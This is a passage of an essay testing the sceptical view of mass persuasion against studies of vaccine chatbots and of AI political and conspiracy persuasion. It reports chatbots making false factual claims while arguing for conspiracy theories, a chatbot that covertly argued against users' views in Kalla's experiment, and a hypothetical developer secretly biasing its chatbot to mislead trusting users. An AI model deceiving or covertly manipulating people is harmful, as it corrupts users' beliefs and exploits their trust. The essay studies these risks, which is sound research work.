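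Hou et al. (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, found almost the reverse. They studied parents of unvaccinated girls aged about 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui province. They randomly assigned 180 school classes, so all the parents in a class received the same treatment. For two weeks, 1,294 parents could use a GPT-4 chatbot that took its facts from a database public health experts had checked. Another 1,377 parents got only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

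By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were bookings, 75 in the chatbot group and 24 in the other, and the researchers relied solely on parents' reports for them. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other.

Yet the share of parents who said they were willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. Confidence in the vaccine rose a little in both, with no significant difference between them. Hou et al. counted every parent who had booked as strongly willing, so willingness should have risen if the chatbot had won over many reluctant parents. It seems more likely that the chatbot prompted already willing parents to act.

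The chatbot could tell parents where to get the vaccine and how to book. In the chatbot group, 49% of parents consulted a health professional about vaccination, compared with 18% in the other group. Their scores on a ten-point test of HPV knowledge also rose by 0.7 points more. But the researchers' staff sent these parents a link to the chatbot every four days. Some of the effect may have come from these reminders, and a text message with a clinic's phone number might have worked about as well. The trial didn't test this, because the other parents received nothing comparable.

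Parents' initial willingness to vaccinate may explain much of the difference between the two HPV trials. In the earlier analysis by Sehgal and colleagues, parents' average likelihood of vaccinating started at only 28 out of 100, so few were ready to act on a prompt. In China, nearly three-quarters were already willing. Even there, most willing parents did not book within two weeks. They had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 to $183 a dose, and the version they preferred often had a waiting list of six months or more.

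The best evidence that a chatbot can increase uptake comes from *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Hong Kong study of 374 people aged 65 or over. None had had the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia and is free for people their age. The participants formed two groups, and both used a chatbot once a month for four sessions. In the control group, the chatbot sent a standard three-minute video, much like the government's publicity, and passed questions to staff, who replied later.

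In the other group, the chatbot first asked people whether they intended to get vaccinated, and chose what to show them accordingly. People with no intention of getting vaccinated saw a doctor explain the risks of the disease. Those who intended to get vaccinated at some point saw a video about safety, in which older people described their mild side effects. Those planning to go within a month got the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals, and the chatbot asked them when and where they would go. The chatbot also answered questions immediately by matching keywords to a database of prepared answers, so it was closer to the French chatbot than to an LLM.

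A year after the sessions ended, 29.4% of this group had been vaccinated, against 18.7% of the control group, or about one extra vaccination for every nine people. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 8% more vaccinations than in the control group to more than twice as many. But all 90 people who said they had been vaccinated sent in a receipt, and the control group also had a chatbot and four monthly reminders, so neither the reminders nor simply having a chatbot can explain the gap.

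This chatbot tried both to change minds and to make vaccination easier to arrange, and the second seems to have mattered more. At the end, 45% of the tailored group still did not intend to get vaccinated, against 51% of the control group. The gap was larger for people who intended to get vaccinated but had no plans to do so soon, who made up 16% of the tailored group and 25% of the control group. The tailored chatbot may therefore have worked mainly by getting such people to the clinic. Wang and colleagues did not test the videos, the help with planning and the instant answers separately, but only 70 of the 187 people in the tailored group asked the chatbot a question.

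## Do persuasive AI conversations undermine the sceptical view?

Mercier's theory predicts that a chatbot can change minds by answering questions. But he also argues that mass persuasion fails partly because campaigns can't argue with each person, which an LLM can do. If the lack of dialogue was what protected the public, his theory implies that mass persuasion should start to work when AI supplies the dialogue.

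The sceptics can reply that few people will have these conversations, or that people will see through a chatbot that argues for something false. The evidence supports the first reply much better than the second.

### Votes, policies and donations

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to read a message or hold a conversation and then answer questions. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 people talked to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) puts the average shift at about 10 points on a 100-point scale, 41% to 52% more than a single written message achieved.

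Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both worked by getting the models to use more information. But where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

Personalisation mattered less, although Mercier had expected that if AI became unusually persuasive, personalisation would be why. He was wrong if personalisation means tailoring a message to someone's age or politics. But his example was Peter Singer answering each reader's objections, which an LLM can do without knowing anything about the reader beforehand.

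The effects are smaller when people are judging politicians they already know well. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 people talk for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political adverts in the previous two elections. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* gives a shift of just over two points for Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Most people can move four points and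 still prefer the same candidate, so a shift of that size doesn't mean that four voters in a hundred changed sides.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who were good at persuasion. Participants discussed a British policy by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

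| Who did the persuading | Shift in attitude (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

After talking to the AI, 48% of the people who had opposed the policy supported it. The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

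The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that used to raise money for the charity. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than a control group, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI's effect was over three times as large, but the total amount people gave after talking to it was not, because the control group gave money too.

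This is good evidence that AI can affect what people do. But it is a weak test of Mercier's view, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is neither costly nor out of character for most people. Inferring actions from attitudes is also risky. In an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots got people to sign real petitions and donate money, but the effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on actions. Conversations full of information, which are the most effective at changing attitudes, were less effective at producing action.

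Most of the change also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. But fading only reduces the influence on decisions made well after the conversation. The charity still keeps the original donations, and a vote counts even if the voter has second thoughts a month later.

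### Does the truth have an advantage?

If people are vigilant, a chatbot should persuade them more easily of true claims than of false ones, because true claims usually have better evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM then argued for or against it.

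With a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. The results were similar with the standard version, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. One person began 49% sure that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% sure by the end.

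Roughly a quarter of the main factual claims that the chatbots made in favour of conspiracy theories were false. Yet participants rated these arguments as stronger than the arguments against the theories, and said they had learned more from them. Similarly, in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, people who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

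These results are a bigger problem for open vigilance than the size of the shifts is. The woman in the tap water example can see that the water is brown. But if a chatbot describes a laboratory test that never took place, and its argument is otherwise reasonable, she can't tell from the conversation that the evidence is false. Her prior beliefs won't help much either if she was already unsure, as Costello's participants were. The chatbot also has nothing to lose by lying, unlike her neighbour.

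Other results from the same experiments support Mercier. Arguments against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of the people who heard them by at least 40 points, while arguments in favour moved only 7% that far. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. The participant who had been 99% sure ended at 10%. When participants wrote mock social media posts, hearing arguments against a theory made the posts much more accurate, while arguments for it had little effect. That fits Mercier's distinction between beliefs that guide what people do and beliefs they merely hold.

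When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against them. So people do respond to the quality of the evidence, at least when the evidence is real. But the researchers' instruction protected them, rather than their own vigilance. Another model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, and that protection also depended on its developer. The remaining 4.6 points may partly reflect true facts used selectively to mislead, a risk one of the researchers points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

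Evidence also matters when the chatbot is telling the truth. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot arguing against conspiracy theories was much less effective when it had to do so without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. A chatbot that provided relevant facts without being told to persuade worked about as well as one that was told to.

Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers the pessimistic reading of such results, in which each side looks for facts that suit it and invents them when it can't find any. Stafford, who ran the British experiment on vaccine dialogues, thinks facts will lose some but not all of their value.

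### Trusting a machine

Vigilance also involves considering what the speaker wants. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment from July 2026 in which people were less persuaded when they knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation also reduced persuasion. In ordinary life, though, a propagandist would not provide such a warning. Announcing the chatbot's intention also did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts*, perhaps because people are more suspicious of a chatbot with a political aim than of one meant to correct a mistake.

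People may also be less vigilant when they know they are talking to a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person, while others knew it was an AI. Those who knew argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI could not change its position, so they saw no point in trying to convince it.

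This counts against the idea that dialogue helps people test an argument, because they test it less when they don't object. But few people have strong views to defend about when to exercise, and they might argue harder about immigration. The finding also can't fully explain why AI beat the debaters, since nobody told those participants that they were talking to a machine.

### Who will have the conversation?

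In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Joshua Kalla, who had earlier worked with David Broockman on studies of campaign contact, tested AI persuasion in ordinary use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

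Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

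The result is the best evidence for the sceptics, because it shows how much less persuasive the same kind of technology is when people use it for their own purposes. But the effect may have been small because people rarely mentioned the policy, because passing remarks don't persuade, or both. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might have had more influence, or it might have annoyed people so much that they left. The experiment also covered only one policy.

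Simon makes a similar argument in recent essays written without Altay or Mercier. He accepts that AI is persuasive and calls this "pretty big news", but says that getting people's attention is much harder than being persuasive. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he adds that participants in these experiments were paid to engage, whereas people elsewhere avoid messages they dislike or find reasons to dismiss them. He is more worried that governments and news organisations will lose trust by using AI carelessly, even if this changes no votes.

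The point about attention is stronger than the point about dismissing unwelcome messages. Nearly half of the people who disagreed with Hackenburg and colleagues' AI changed sides once they talked to it, so they didn't find it easy to dismiss. But the researchers say that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get from people who aren't paid.

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms found it hard to get voters to talk to chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that in one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters who received such texts replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*,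 reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) agreed to discuss politics with an AI.

Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated adverts, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because adverts are not conversations and the Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts.

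### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts a million voters about a policy on the ballot. The calculation below combines Tadepalli's response rates with the 21-point shift from Kalla's open conversation, using the midpoint of 15% for those who stay. The final rate is an assumption, probably a generous one, since only about a third of the shift in Lin's experiment lasted for weeks.

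| Step | Rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the text | | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Stay for a long conversation | 15% | 2,550 |
| Change their mind | 21% | About 535 |
| Vote accordingly | One third | About 180 |

By far the biggest loss comes before persuasion starts, because only about one voter in 390 has a long conversation. If the chatbot convinced every one of those 2,550 people, the campaign would still gain only 850 votes. If the chatbot stayed as persuasive but one recipient in ten talked to it at length, the campaign would gain 7,000. Even if everyone who replied counted as a full conversation, the gain would be about 1,190 votes, or one for every 840 people texted. That is close to Kalla and Broockman's estimate of one in 800 for ordinary campaign contact.

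Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Simon cites work by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. LLMs save only a quarter to a half because getting people's attention is still expensive.

A company that runs a popular chatbot does not have this problem, because its users come to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If a company secretly biased its chatbot and moved opinion by one percentage point, as in Kalla's experiment, it would change the views of 10,000 of every million users. At the same final rate, about 3,300 of them would vote accordingly, far more than the text campaign achieves with its much more persuasive conversations. An estimate this small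 could easily be due to chance, and the company would risk a scandal if anyone found out. But lack of attention is a poor reason to dismiss this danger, which Simon and Altay acknowledged in 2025.

### Helpful and harmful chatbots

Altay and Mercier hoped that a chatbot could help persuade many people to get vaccinated, but they expect chatbots that spread misinformation to have little effect. These positions are consistent if true arguments persuade better than false ones, but Costello's results cast doubt on that assumption when the chatbot is free to invent evidence.

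They could argue instead that helpful chatbots are in more demand, since people who are worried about a vaccine may look for a health ministry's chatbot, while hardly anyone looks for one that will mislead them. But the people who most need a vaccine chatbot may be the least likely to open one, so limited attention reduces the good that chatbots can do as well as the harm. The sceptics can consistently say that both kinds of chatbot are persuasive in conversation but have little effect on a whole population. Altay and Mercier's own experiment fits this position, since the difference between its two groups disappeared within a couple of weeks.

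The argument from demand also assumes that people know which kind of chatbot they are using. A parent who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether a vaccine is safe wants an accurate answer, but she can't easily tell whether she has received one. She may trust the chatbot because it has been right about other things, which is a sensible use of open vigilance. A developer could exploit that trust by keeping its chatbot accurate on most subjects and using it to mislead her on a few.
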